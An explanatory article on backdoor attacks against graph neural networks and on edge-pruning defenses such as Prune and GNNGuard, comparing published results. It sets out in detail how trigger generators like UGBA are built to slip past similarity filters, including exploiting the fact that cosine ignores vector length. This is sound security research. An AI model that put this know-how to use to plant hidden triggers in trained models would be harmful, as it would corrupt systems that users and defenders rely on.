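# Structure purification and edge pruning defenses against graph backdoors

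## What a graph backdoor is and what the defender can see

A graph backdoor is a hidden rule inside a graph neural network (GNN), a type of model that classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbors. An attacker plants the rule by attaching a small subgraph, the trigger, to a few nodes of the training graph and giving those nodes a false label. The trained GNN classifies ordinary nodes about as well as a clean one, but assigns the attacker's chosen class to most nodes that carry a trigger.

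*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how a graph backdoor attack might work on a social network that trains a GNN to find malicious users. Many labels come from user reports, so an attacker can supply false ones. A few fake accounts that link to a real account can serve as the trigger.

Structure purification is an attempt to undo a graph backdoor attack by removing suspicious edges or nodes. The simplest version, Prune, cuts edges between nodes with dissimilar features. The rationale for this depends on how a GNN uses edges.

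### Graphs, message passing and homophily

An attributed graph $\mathcal{G}=(\mathcal{V},\mathcal{E},\mathbf{X})$ consists of $N$ nodes, the edges between them, and a feature vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ for each node. The adjacency matrix $\mathbf{A}$ has $\mathbf{A}_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and 0 otherwise. In Cora, a small dataset that most papers on graph backdoors use, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and each paper belongs to one of seven classes. Node classification means predicting the classes of unlabeled nodes after training on a few labeled ones.

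GNNs do this by message passing: each layer of the network replaces a node's representation with a mixture of its own and its neighbors' representations. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard model in this literature, one layer computes

$$\mathbf{H}^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde{\mathbf{D}}^{-\frac12}(\mathbf{A}+\mathbf{I})\tilde{\mathbf{D}}^{-\frac12}\,\mathbf{H}^{(l)}\mathbf{W}^{(l)}\right).$$

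Each row of $\mathbf{H}^{(l)}$ represents one node at layer $l$, and $\mathbf{H}^{(0)}$ is $\mathbf{X}$. Adding the identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ gives every node an edge to itself, so its own features stay in the sum. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{D}}$ holds each node's number of neighbors plus one. $\mathbf{W}^{(l)}$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Neighbor $j$ enters node $i$'s sum with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $\tilde{\mathbf{D}}$. After two layers, the usual depth, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it.

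Suppose a paper in Cora has four neighbors, about the average for that dataset, and each of them also has four. An attacker connects a new node to the paper, and connects that node to two more new nodes. In the next layer, the paper's own features have weight 1/6, about 0.17. Each real neighbor has weight $1/\sqrt{6\cdot 5}$, about 0.18, and the new node has weight $1/\sqrt{6\cdot 4}$, about 0.20. So one added edge gives the attacker's node more weight than any real neighbor. The attacker cannot set $\mathbf{W}$ directly but can choose the new node's features freely, and if those features are extreme or well chosen, a weight of 0.20 can be enough to determine the result. The other two new nodes affect the paper through the first one, in the second layer.

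All of the trigger's influence has to pass through the edge or edges that connect it to the paper. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attack fails if those edges are removed. The defender's difficulty is finding them.

One possible clue is homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to be alike in features or label. Papers tend to cite papers on the same subject, and friends tend to share interests. The usual measure of likeness between two feature vectors is cosine similarity,

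$$\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{x}_i^\top\mathbf{x}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_j\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores the vectors' lengths. One can apply it to the two ends of an edge, or compare a node with its whole neighborhood. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, take the second route and define the feature-based homophily of a node $v$ as

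$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{feat}}(v)=\text{sim}\big(\mathbf{x}_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{\mathbf{x}_u:u\in\mathcal{N}(v)\}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbors, AGGR combines their features into one vector, and sim is a similarity such as the cosine.

Clean graphs vary widely in homophily. Pan and Chen measured an average of 0.18 for clean nodes in Cora and 0.26 in PubMed, a larger citation network. The average was 0.32 in Flickr, a graph built from image captions, and 0.83 in OGB-arxiv, the largest of the three citation networks. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable in Cora but very suspicious in OGB-arxiv, so no single cutoff suits both.

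### How an attacker plants the backdoor

The attack has five steps. The attacker carries out all of them except the fourth.

1. The attacker chooses a set of victim nodes $\mathcal{V}_B$ in the training graph. Early attacks choose them at random. A budget caps their number, since a large set is easier to notice.
2. The attacker attaches a trigger $g_i$ to each victim $v_i$. A trigger usually consists of three new nodes with features of their own, some edges among them, and at least one edge to the victim. The number of connecting edges is not constant even within one attack. For DPGBA, a 2024 attack whose triggers imitate clean nodes, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, found a single connecting edge on Cora and three on OGB-arxiv.
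3. The attacker changes each victim's label to the target class $y_t$. Clean-label variants, which Yang and colleagues also test, skip this step by choosing victims that already belong to that class.
4. The defender trains a GNN on the resulting graph in the ordinary way.
5. At test time the attacker attaches a trigger to whichever node should receive the target class.

The attacker needs no access to the training run, because ordinary training does the work. If $\mathcal{V}_L$ is the set of honestly labeled nodes, $f$ the GNN and $a(v_i,g_i)$ the victim with its trigger attached, training on the poisoned graph amounts to minimizing

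$$\sum_{v_i\in\mathcal{V}_L}\ell\big(f(v_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{v_i\in\mathcal{V}_B}\ell\big(f(a(v_i,g_i)),y_t\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the stated label a low probability. The first sum keeps the model accurate on clean nodes. The second pushes it to fit the false labels. The victims typically come from several classes and have little in common except the trigger, so relying on the trigger is the easiest way to fit them.

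Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the training data but does not know the architecture of the GNN that the defender will train. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model, typically a two-layer GCN, designs triggers against it, and relies on them also working on the defender's model. Once the backdoor is in place, the trigger generator needs only 0.0017 seconds per test node, whereas older attacks that rewire a graph have to search for the best edges to change for every new target.

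### SBA and GTA

Two papers from June 2020 each present their attack as the first backdoor on GNNs. Later work uses both attacks as baselines but usually adapts them, because neither paper is mainly about poisoning a graph for node classification.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, proposed the subgraph-based attack that later papers abbreviate to SBA. They attacked graph classification, where the model labels a whole graph. Their trigger was one random subgraph shared by all poisoned examples. To generate it, they chose a number of nodes and a density, then connected each pair of nodes with a probability equal to that density (the Erdős–Rényi model). They rejected a fully connected trigger because a defender could search for such subgraphs. For node classification, Dai and colleagues attached the random subgraph to each victim node and used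 two methods to set its features. SBA-Samp copies features from nodes in the training graph, while SBA-Gen draws them from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes' features.

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) introduced GTA, an attack that replaced the fixed subgraph with a generator, a small neural network that produces a separate trigger for each input. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) identifies this generator as a main difference between GTA and the fixed-subgraph attack. GTA encodes the part of the graph around the insertion point and then outputs both the trigger's features and its edges. Training alternates between an update that keeps the model's behavior on clean inputs close to the original and one that adjusts the generator so that triggered inputs look like the target class to the model. In the original setting, the attacker tampers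 with a pre-trained model and passes it on. The later node-classification papers keep the generator but use it to poison training data, with randomly chosen victims. GTA's objective has no term that makes the trigger resemble its surroundings.

Triggers tailored to each input succeed more often than fixed ones. In node-classification tests by Xi and colleagues, tailored triggers made the model misclassify 89.7% of the targeted nodes in a graph of Bitcoin transactions and 69.1% in a graph of Facebook pages. The best fixed trigger reached 68.6% and 59.6%. Dai and colleagues found a wider gap on OGB-arxiv when the attacker had few victims. With 80 victims, GTA succeeded on 37.4% of test nodes and both versions of SBA on less than 0.1%. With 2,400 victims, GTA reached 94.8%, and the two versions of SBA reached 75.5% and 85.9%.

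GTA's triggers are also easy to tell apart from their surroundings. On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes average 0.83 on Pan and Chen's homophily measure, while GTA's trigger nodes average −0.10 and the victim nodes they attach to fall to 0.58. The trigger nodes' average is also slightly negative on the other three datasets. Prune exploits this gap, and the attacks that followed were designed to close it.

### The defender's position

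The defender has the poisoned training graph, including its nodes, edges, features and labels, and can alter it and train any model on it. The defender does not know which nodes are victims, which are trigger nodes, or which class is the target. Pan and Chen also assume the defender does not know the type of attack, so the trigger might not be a subgraph. The defender has no clean copy of the graph for comparison, and in practice may not know whether anyone has attacked it.

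With 565 victims and three-node triggers on OGB-arxiv, victims and trigger nodes together make up under 2% of the training graph. Victims are labeled nodes whose label is usually wrong, while trigger nodes are usually unlabeled, so a method that inspects labels can directly find only victims.

The test nodes arrive on a graph that the defender has not seen. The literature describes this as the inductive setting, and it matches a platform that trains a model once and then applies it to new users. Some of the new nodes carry triggers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues write the defender's goal as

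$$\min_f \sum_{v_i\in\mathcal{V}_{UC}}\ell\big(f(v_i),y_i\big)-\sum_{v_j\in\mathcal{V}_{UB}}\ell\big(f(\tilde v_j),y_t\big),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_{UC}$ holds the clean test nodes, $\mathcal{V}_{UB}$ the triggered ones, and $\tilde v_j$ is a node with its trigger attached. In words, the model should be right on clean nodes and should not answer $y_t$ on triggered ones. Nobody can minimize this directly, since the defender has neither the test nodes nor $y_t$ at training time. Every practical defense optimizes some substitute that it can compute from the poisoned graph.

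A defender can step in at three points:

- **Before training**, by deleting suspicious edges or nodes, or by discarding suspicious labels, and then training as usual.
- **During training**, by changing the loss so that the model becomes less confident in the target class on the nodes under suspicion.
- **At prediction**, by cleaning the new graph before the model classifies its nodes.

Many defenses work both on the training graph and at prediction. Yang and colleagues note that Prune and outlier detection (OD), which removes nodes that look unlike the rest of the data, can be used at either stage, although their comparison applies both only to the training graph. The choice matters because a model trained on a cleaned graph can still respond to some triggers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues considered training a detector to strip triggers from each incoming graph at prediction, but decided against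 it. The detector would have to run on every new graph and, when the trigger is a subgraph, judge several nodes and their interactions together.

### Metrics, datasets and budgets

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{triggered test nodes classified as } y_t}{\text{all triggered test nodes}}.$$

When computing attack success rate (ASR), Yang and colleagues count only nodes whose true class is not $y_t$. Otherwise, correctly classifying a node that belongs to $y_t$ would count as a successful attack. Even a model with no backdoor misclassifies some nodes as $y_t$, so a good defense need not bring ASR to zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use random guessing as a reference point, which would give an ASR of 14.3% on Cora, with its seven classes, and 2.5% on OGB-arxiv, with its forty. A remaining ASR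 of 10% is below chance on Cora but four times chance on OGB-arxiv.

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test nodes that the model classifies correctly. It is only informative when compared with the baseline accuracy of a model with no attack or defense. Dai and colleagues report baselines of about 83% on Cora, 85% on PubMed, 46% on Flickr and 65.5% on OGB-arxiv, averaged over three GNN architectures.

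Defenses that flag particular nodes are also scored on precision, the share of flagged nodes that are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned nodes that are flagged. If a graph has 40 victims and a defense flags 50 nodes, 36 of them victims, its precision is 72% and its recall is 90%. Low precision reduces clean accuracy, because the defender deletes or penalizes clean nodes. Low recall leaves part of the poison in place. Some papers score only victims, while Yang and colleagues score victims and trigger nodes separately.

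The standard protocol sets aside 20% of a dataset's nodes as the unseen graph, attaches triggers to half of them to measure ASR, and leaves the other half clean to measure accuracy. On Cora, each measurement uses only about 270 nodes, so one node changes the result by more than a third of a percentage point.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Victims, smaller budget | Victims, larger budget | Nodes per trigger |
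|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 10 | 40 | 3 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 40 | 160 | 3 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 7 | 80 | 160 | 3 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 160 | 565 | 3 |

The edge counts come from Dai and colleagues. Yang and colleagues report roughly twice as many edges for the three citation networks, as expected if each edge is stored once in each direction. The Flickr count is the same in both papers, so it probably already includes both directions.

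The smaller budgets also come from Dai and colleagues, who wanted to show that an attack could succeed with few victims. The larger ones come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues and from Pan and Chen. Yang and colleagues mix the two, with 10 victims on Cora and 40 on PubMed but 160 on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv. On Cora, ten victims and their triggers make up about 2% of the poisoned training graph, and forty make up about 7%.

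## Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes

To run Prune, the defender computes the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of each pair of connected nodes, deletes the edges with the lowest scores and trains a GNN on the remaining graph. Dai and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to test how easily a defender could defeat the backdoor attacks of the time. They deleted about 10% of the edges, which, because graphs differ in homophily, meant a cosine cutoff of about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on PubMed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv.

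Suppose each node has three features and a victim node has the vector (1, 1, 0). One of its real neighbors has (1, 0.8, 0.1), and a crude trigger node has (0, 0.2, 3). The cosine between the victim and the real neighbor is

$$\frac{1\cdot 1+1\cdot 0.8+0\cdot 0.1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1.65}}\approx 0.99,$$

and the cosine between the victim and the trigger node is

$$\frac{1\cdot 0+1\cdot 0.2+0\cdot 3}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{9.04}}\approx 0.05.$$

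All four cutoffs remove the second edge and keep the first. Without the second edge, the trigger node passes no information to the victim, so the model can't learn to associate the trigger with the target label.

Pruning leaves the victim node with its false label, so the model still trains on a wrong answer. Any victim whose trigger survives pruning still reinforces the backdoor. Prune+LD therefore also discards the labels of the nodes that the deleted edges joined.

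Both versions also remove many legitimate edges. A Cora training graph with 80% of the nodes has roughly 3,500 of the 5,429 edges, so a 10% cut deletes about 350. Ten three-node triggers have only about 40 edges in total. Even if every trigger edge falls below the cutoff, about nine in ten of the deleted edges are real citations, and Prune+LD discards clean labels as well. A later section covers the resulting loss in clean accuracy.

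### Earlier defenses: GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard

The idea behind Prune came from work on attacks that use no trigger. Before graph backdoors, researchers had shown that an attacker could make a GNN misclassify one chosen node by adding or deleting a few edges around it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, found that adversarial attacks added edges more often than they removed them, and that the new edges tended to connect nodes with different features and labels. In one run on a citation graph, the Nettack attack targeted a paper with three neighbors, deleting its edge to a similar paper and adding edges to two papers that shared no features with it. Changing edges also did more damage than changing features, because a new edge shifts every dimension of the average that a GCN computes, while a changed feature shifts only one dimension and can be outweighed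 by the node's other neighbors.

Their first defense kept every edge and let the GCN learn a weight for each one during training, starting from the attacked graph. Without the defense, the model misclassified the target node with a confidence of 0.998, and with it, the model predicted the correct class with a confidence of 0.912. Most of the edges between the target and dissimilar nodes ended up with low weights.

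Learning a weight for every edge adds many parameters, so Wu and colleagues replaced it with a rule that needs no training. Their nodes had binary features, each marking whether a word occurs in a paper, so they used the Jaccard similarity,

$$J_{u,v}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the features that both nodes have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that only one of them has. They deleted every edge with a score of exactly 0 and then trained a GCN as usual. Later papers call this method GCN-Jaccard or GNN-Jaccard. Wu and colleagues tested it against four attacks, each on 40 target nodes. Without the defense, the GCN classified at most two of the 40 correctly. With it, the GCN got 24 to 31 right on Cora and 31 to 33 right on Citeseer, another citation network.

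Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, returned to weights but computed them from similarity instead of learning each one separately. GNN-Jaccard compares raw features once, before training. GNNGuard compares the nodes' current representations at every layer of the network. At layer $k$ it takes the cosine $s_{uv}^k$ between the representations of node $u$ and its neighbor $v$ and turns it into a weight,

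$$\alpha_{uv}^k=\frac{s_{uv}^k}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}^k}\cdot\frac{\hat N_u^k}{\hat N_u^k+1},$$

where the sum runs over all of $u$'s neighbors and $\hat N_u^k$ is the number of neighbors whose similarity to $u$ is not zero. The node's own representation gets the weight $1/(\hat N_u^k+1)$. In the three-feature example, the victim would give itself a weight of 0.33, its real neighbor 0.64 and the crude trigger node 0.03.

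Reweighting an edge instead of deleting it lets a legitimate but unusual neighbor still influence the prediction. But reweighting is easier for an attacker to overcome. If the attacker multiplies the crude trigger's features by ten, to (0, 2, 30), its cosine similarity with the victim does not change, so the edge's weight stays at 0.03, but the message becomes ten times larger. Deleting the edge blocks the message whatever its size.

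GNNGuard therefore also has a cutting step. For each edge, a small learned function takes the two weights $\alpha_{uv}^k$ and $\alpha_{vu}^k$, and the edge's weight becomes zero if the output falls below a threshold that the user sets. A last step blends each layer's weights with those of the layer before:

$$\omega_{uv}^k=\beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1}+(1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^k.$$

Here $\hat\alpha_{uv}^k$ is the weight after cutting and $\beta$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The blending keeps training stable when one layer cuts many edges at once. It also lets an edge keep part of its first-layer weight even if the second layer cuts it.

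Zhang and Zitnik measured what each part contributes by running Nettack on OGB-arxiv. A plain GCN classified 23.5% of the target nodes correctly, GNN-Jaccard 30.5%, their method with weights but no pruning 35.0%, and their full method 42.5%.

A weakness of GNNGuard is that its formula for $\alpha$ weights each neighbor by its similarity relative to that of the other neighbors. If a node has a single neighbor, the fraction $s/s$ equals 1 and the neighbor's weight is one half, however dissimilar the two nodes are. The cutting step uses only these relative weights, so it cannot detect the dissimilarity either. A poorly connected node can therefore receive most of its input from an attached trigger, through an edge that Prune's absolute cutoff would have removed.

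### Prune against SBA and GTA

Neither SBA nor GTA is designed to make a trigger resemble the node it attaches to. Dai and colleagues tested how much this weakens the attacks when the 10% of edges with the lowest cosine similarity are deleted. They used OGB-arxiv with 2,400 victims and GraphSAGE, a common alternative to the GCN. The figures are ASRs in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Defense | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
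|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 70.8 | 94.8 |
| Prune | 8.9 | 31.2 | 1.4 |
| Prune+LD | 3.2 | 15.3 | 0.04 |

(The same paper's test of attack budgets gives higher undefended rates for SBA at 2,400 victims, 75.5% and 85.9%, and does not explain the gap.)

GTA was the strongest attack with no defense but the weakest against Prune, because its triggers differ so much from the nodes around them. SBA-Gen kept more of its effectiveness than any other attack. It draws trigger features from a Gaussian distribution fitted to real nodes, and because connected nodes in OGB-arxiv are so alike, some of these random nodes are probably similar enough to the victim for their edges to survive pruning.

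At this budget, discarding labels roughly halved the attack success rate that SBA-Gen retained after pruning. With 2,400 victims, hundreds of poisoned examples remain in the training set even if only a modest share of triggers survive pruning. At the smaller budgets that most later papers use, Prune alone reduced the attack success rate of both versions of SBA to about 0% on OGB-arxiv.

### How UGBA passes the filter

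The paper that introduced Prune also introduced an attack that defeats it, the Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack (UGBA). Dai and colleagues started from GTA's idea of a generator that makes a separate trigger for each node, but changed which nodes the attacker poisons and what the generator optimizes.

GTA picks its victims at random. UGBA first trains a GCN on the labeled nodes and then, within each class except the target class, groups the nodes' representations into clusters. It looks for victims that lie near the center of a cluster and have few neighbors. Central nodes are representative, so a trigger that works on them should work on many others. Nodes with few neighbors spread the false label less widely, which protects clean accuracy. The score is

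$$m(v_i)=\lVert \mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_c\rVert_2+\lambda\cdot\deg(v_i),$$

with $\mathbf{h}_i$ the node's representation, $\mathbf{h}_c$ the cluster center and $\lambda$ a weight on the number of neighbors. (The paper says that the attack selects the nodes with the highest scores, but its reasoning calls for the lowest.)

The second change is what gets UGBA past Prune. The generator is a small neural network that takes the features of node $v_i$ and outputs the features of the trigger nodes and the edges among them. During training it pays a penalty for every trigger edge whose cosine falls below a threshold $T$:

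$$\text{penalty}=\sum_{i}\,\sum_{(j,k)\in E_i}\max\big(0,\ T-\cos(\mathbf{x}_j,\mathbf{x}_k)\big).$$

The set $E_i$ contains the edges inside the trigger for $v_i$ and the edge that connects it to $v_i$. The penalty is a hinge: with $T=0.5$, an edge with a cosine of 0.05 adds 0.45, while an edge with a cosine of 0.6 adds nothing. Because the penalty is zero above $T$, it doesn't push the generator to make the trigger any more similar, which leaves more room to optimize the attack. The first sum runs over every node in the training graph, not only the victims, because the generator must later produce passable triggers for unseen test nodes.

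The full objective adds this penalty, weighted by $\beta$, to a loss that is low when the attacker's surrogate GCN assigns triggered nodes to the target class. Training alternates between five updates of the surrogate on the poisoned graph and one update of the generator. The extra computation is small. On OGB-arxiv, 200 rounds of training took 41.8 seconds, compared with 37.7 for GTA.

Dai and colleagues used the smaller victim budgets, from 10 nodes on Cora to 160 on OGB-arxiv, and averaged ASR over three GNN architectures.

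| Dataset | Prune's cutoff | UGBA's $T$ | GTA, no defense | GTA, Prune | UGBA, no defense | UGBA, Prune | UGBA, Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.1 | 0.5 | 90.3% | 17.6% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| PubMed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 86.6% | 28.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Flickr | 0.4 | 0.5 | 88.6% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75.0% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.0% |

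Under Prune, GTA's attack success rate falls to about chance or below, where chance is 14.3% on Cora and 33.3% on PubMed. The zeros on Flickr need careful interpretation because SBA scores 0% there even with no defense, which suggests that a model on that graph rarely predicts the target class unless a backdoor makes it do so.

Prune has little effect on UGBA. The only large drop in ASR in the detailed results is on Flickr with GAT, an architecture that learns how much weight to give each neighbor. ASR fell there from 96.5% to 72.2%, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points over five runs, which lowered the Flickr average to 90.3%. With the other two architectures, ASR on Flickr under Prune was 98.9% and 99.9%.

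On OGB-arxiv, a two-node trigger did as well as a five-node one, with an ASR of about 94% under both Prune and Prune+LD. A single-node trigger still reached 77.7% under Prune and 65.2% under Prune+LD.

To test the penalty's effect, Dai and colleagues removed it by setting $\beta$ to 0 and ran the attack on PubMed and OGB-arxiv. Under Prune+LD, the full attack beat this version by a large margin, and it beat a version with neither the penalty nor the careful choice of victims by a similar margin. Keeping the penalty but choosing victims at random lowered ASR and made it vary more from run to run. These results fit the design, in which choosing good victims makes a small budget more effective and the penalty helps the triggers pass the filter.

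### Cosine ignores length

It is not obvious how a trigger can push a victim node's prediction toward another class when the trigger's features point in the same direction as the victim's.

Part of the answer is that cosine similarity compares only direction. Take the victim (1, 1, 0) again, and replace the crude trigger with an aligned one, (5, 5, 0.5). Their cosine is

$$\frac{5+5}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{50.25}}\approx 0.998.$$

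This is higher than the 0.99 of the real neighbor, so Prune would cut the real citation before it cut the trigger edge. Yet the trigger's feature vector is five times as long as the victim's. The two differences from the crude trigger appear side by side here:

| Node | Features | Cosine with victim | Distance from victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real neighbor | (1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Crude trigger | (0, 0.2, 3) | 0.05 | 3.26 |
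| Aligned trigger | (5, 5, 0.5) | 0.998 | 5.68 |

Measured by ordinary straight-line distance, the aligned trigger is further from the victim than the crude one.

Message passing adds whole vectors, so their lengths affect the result. If the GCN layer is simplified to a plain average of a node and its neighbors, the victim and its real neighbor average to (1, 0.9, 0.05) without a trigger and (2.33, 2.27, 0.2) with the aligned trigger attached. The trigger contributes 5 of the 7 units in the first feature's sum. A hidden unit that subtracts 1.5 from the first feature and outputs 0 when the result is negative would give 0 for the clean node and 0.83 for the triggered one. The next layer can map that output to the target class.

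GNNGuard does no better here. It would give the victim, the real neighbor and the aligned trigger about a third of the weight each, with the trigger very slightly ahead of the neighbor.

UGBA's penalty ignores the length of feature vectors, as Prune does, because both use the same cosine similarity. The generator's output layer is an unrestricted linear map, so it doesn't limit their length either. Even $T=1$, which would force every trigger node's vector to point in the same direction as its victim's, would leave length unconstrained. Outlier detection, the subject of the next section, looks at each node's features as a whole, so it catches many of UGBA's triggers.

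Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes worked so well for Wu and colleagues because older attacks such as Nettack mostly connect nodes that already exist. An existing node that pulls the target toward another class usually has features typical of that class, so it tends to differ from the target. A backdoor attacker creates the trigger nodes and can look for features that are similar to the target's and still make the attack work.

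### Why a higher cutoff does not help

A natural defense against UGBA is to prune more edges. How well this works depends on where the trigger edges rank among the clean ones by node similarity.

If trigger edges have the same distribution of similarities as clean edges, deleting the lowest-scoring share $q$ of all edges removes a share $q$ of the trigger edges, just as random deletion would. If each trigger connects to its victim by one edge, deleting 10% of edges disconnects 10% of the triggers, and disconnecting 90% of them requires deleting 90% of edges. If a trigger has $m$ connecting edges whose scores are independent, at least one survives with probability $1-q^m$. With three connecting edges and half of all edges deleted, that probability is 87.5%.

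If the penalty holds and every trigger edge scores at least $T$, the defender is worse off, because raising the cutoff removes every clean edge below $T$ before it removes any trigger edge. On Cora, the cutoff would have to rise from 0.1 to above 0.5. Clean nodes there have an average similarity of only 0.18 to their neighborhoods, so a cutoff of 0.5 would delete most of the real citations. The attacker has less margin on OGB-arxiv, where $T$ and the cutoff are both about 0.8. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 might remove triggers trained at 0.8, but it would also remove much of the graph, since clean nodes average 0.83. The attacker can also raise $T$.

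Measurements suggest that real UGBA triggers fall between these two cases. Dai and colleagues found that on OGB-arxiv, GTA's trigger edges had low similarities while UGBA's were hard to tell from clean ones. Pan, Chen and colleagues later computed the feature-based homophily of UGBA's trigger nodes on all four datasets and found averages a little below those of clean nodes, with 0.16 against 0.18 on Cora, 0.20 against 0.26 on PubMed, 0.28 against 0.32 on Flickr and 0.80 against 0.83 on OGB-arxiv. The Cora average of 0.16 is well under the threshold $T$ of 0.5 that Dai and colleagues used. Either Pan and colleagues' attack had a lower $T$, or the generator accepted some of the penalty in exchange for a stronger attack, which the objective allows. The triggers still passed Prune because its cutoff was even lower.

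An attacker needs a rough idea of the defender's cutoff. When Dai and colleagues varied $T$ against Prune+LD, the attack worked on PubMed once $T$ was above 0.2 and on OGB-arxiv once it was above about 0.8, which are the cutoffs the defender used on those graphs. They suggest setting $T$ from the graph's average edge similarity, which anyone who can read the training data can compute, so the attacker does not have to guess.

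### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later papers use Prune mainly as a baseline for new defenses. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, tested it on a two-layer GCN with three runs per setting and a larger poisoning budget, up to 5% of the nodes. (Dai also led the work on UGBA.) Pan and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 with 40 to 565 victims and five runs. Both included GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. The ASRs under Prune were:

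| Attack | Test | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 2025 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| GTA | 2026 | 20.6% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| UGBA | 2025 | 97.0% | 93.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| UGBA | 2026 | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| DPGBA | 2025 | 93.8% | 53.8% | 65.0% | 21.3% |
| DPGBA | 2026 | 20.8% | 40.7% | 91.7% | 0.2% |

The results for GTA and UGBA match those from 2023. Across three papers and a wide range of budgets, Prune stops GTA, which ignores similarity, but has no effect on UGBA, which optimizes for it.

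Prune has mixed results against DPGBA. DPGBA's generator learns to produce nodes that resemble clean nodes in general, but not necessarily the victim they attach to. Pan and colleagues found that its trigger nodes have an average homophily of only 0.09 on OGB-arxiv, and Prune largely stops the attack there in both tests. However, average homophily does not fully explain Prune's results. On Flickr, the trigger nodes of GTA and DPGBA have almost the same average, about −0.1, yet in the 2026 test Prune reduced GTA's attack success rate to zero and left DPGBA's at 91.7%. A trigger with a low average can still have a connecting edge that scores above the cutoff, and one such edge may be enough for the attack to work.

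The 65.0% for DPGBA on Flickr in the 2025 test has a standard deviation of 45 points. With three runs, two results near 97% and one near 1% would produce that spread. The two tests also give very different results for DPGBA on Cora, and a later section discusses such conflicts.

GNNGuard does worse than Prune against backdoors in some settings. Against GTA on Cora, Feng and colleagues measured an ASR of 98.8% with GNNGuard and 4.7% with Prune. The relative weights may be one reason, since a trigger gets a large share of the weight at a node with few other neighbors. Another may be that GNNGuard's second layer compares representations learned from the poisoned labels, so training can make the representations of a victim and its trigger similar. In 2023, Dai and colleagues found that UGBA kept an ASR of 99.9% on Flickr and 96.9% on OGB-arxiv against GNNGuard. Two attacks that inject nodes only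 at test time, without poisoning the training data, reached about 56% and 42%. Pan and colleagues' results for UGBA against GNNGuard are much lower, from 0% on Flickr to 78.7% on OGB-arxiv, but in their test DPGBA reached 89% or more on every dataset.

Newer attacks give Prune fewer edges to remove. Pan and colleagues also tested SPEAR, which writes its trigger into the victim's own features and adds no edges. With Prune applied, SPEAR's ASR was still between 95% and 99.6%.

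*Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) attacks GraphCLIP, a pretrained model that pairs a graph encoder with a language model and classifies nodes by their text. Users adapt GraphCLIP to a task by training a short vector, called a prompt, while the rest of the model stays fixed, and the attacker supplies a poisoned prompt. The attacker cannot write feature vectors directly here, because the system computes them from text. The attack, DTGBA, therefore edits the victim's text slightly and connects the victim to existing nodes from the same graph. It favors nodes similar to the victim and reuses UGBA's hinge penalty to keep them similar.

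Xue and colleagues ran Prune with a fixed cutoff of 0.2. DTGBA's ASR rose from 92.9% to 94.5% on Cora and fell from 95.3% to 91.5% on Citeseer. More surprisingly, Prune also failed against GTA, whose ASR on Cora only fell from 67.7% to 66.1%. The likely reason is that Xue and colleagues had to adapt GTA to the setting by leaving the trigger nodes' original features unchanged, so GTA's generator could no longer produce the unusual features that let Prune detect its triggers on an ordinary GNN.

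Clean edges can also violate the assumption that neighbors are alike. A heterogeneous graph has several types of nodes, such as authors, papers and venues, and a valid edge can connect two nodes with very different features. *HeteroHBA* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack on such graphs, argues that pruning by cosine similarity deletes valid edges between dissimilar nodes and misses poisoned edges between nodes whose feature vectors point in the same direction but are far apart. Removing a small fraction of the least similar edges changed the attack's success rate little in most cases.

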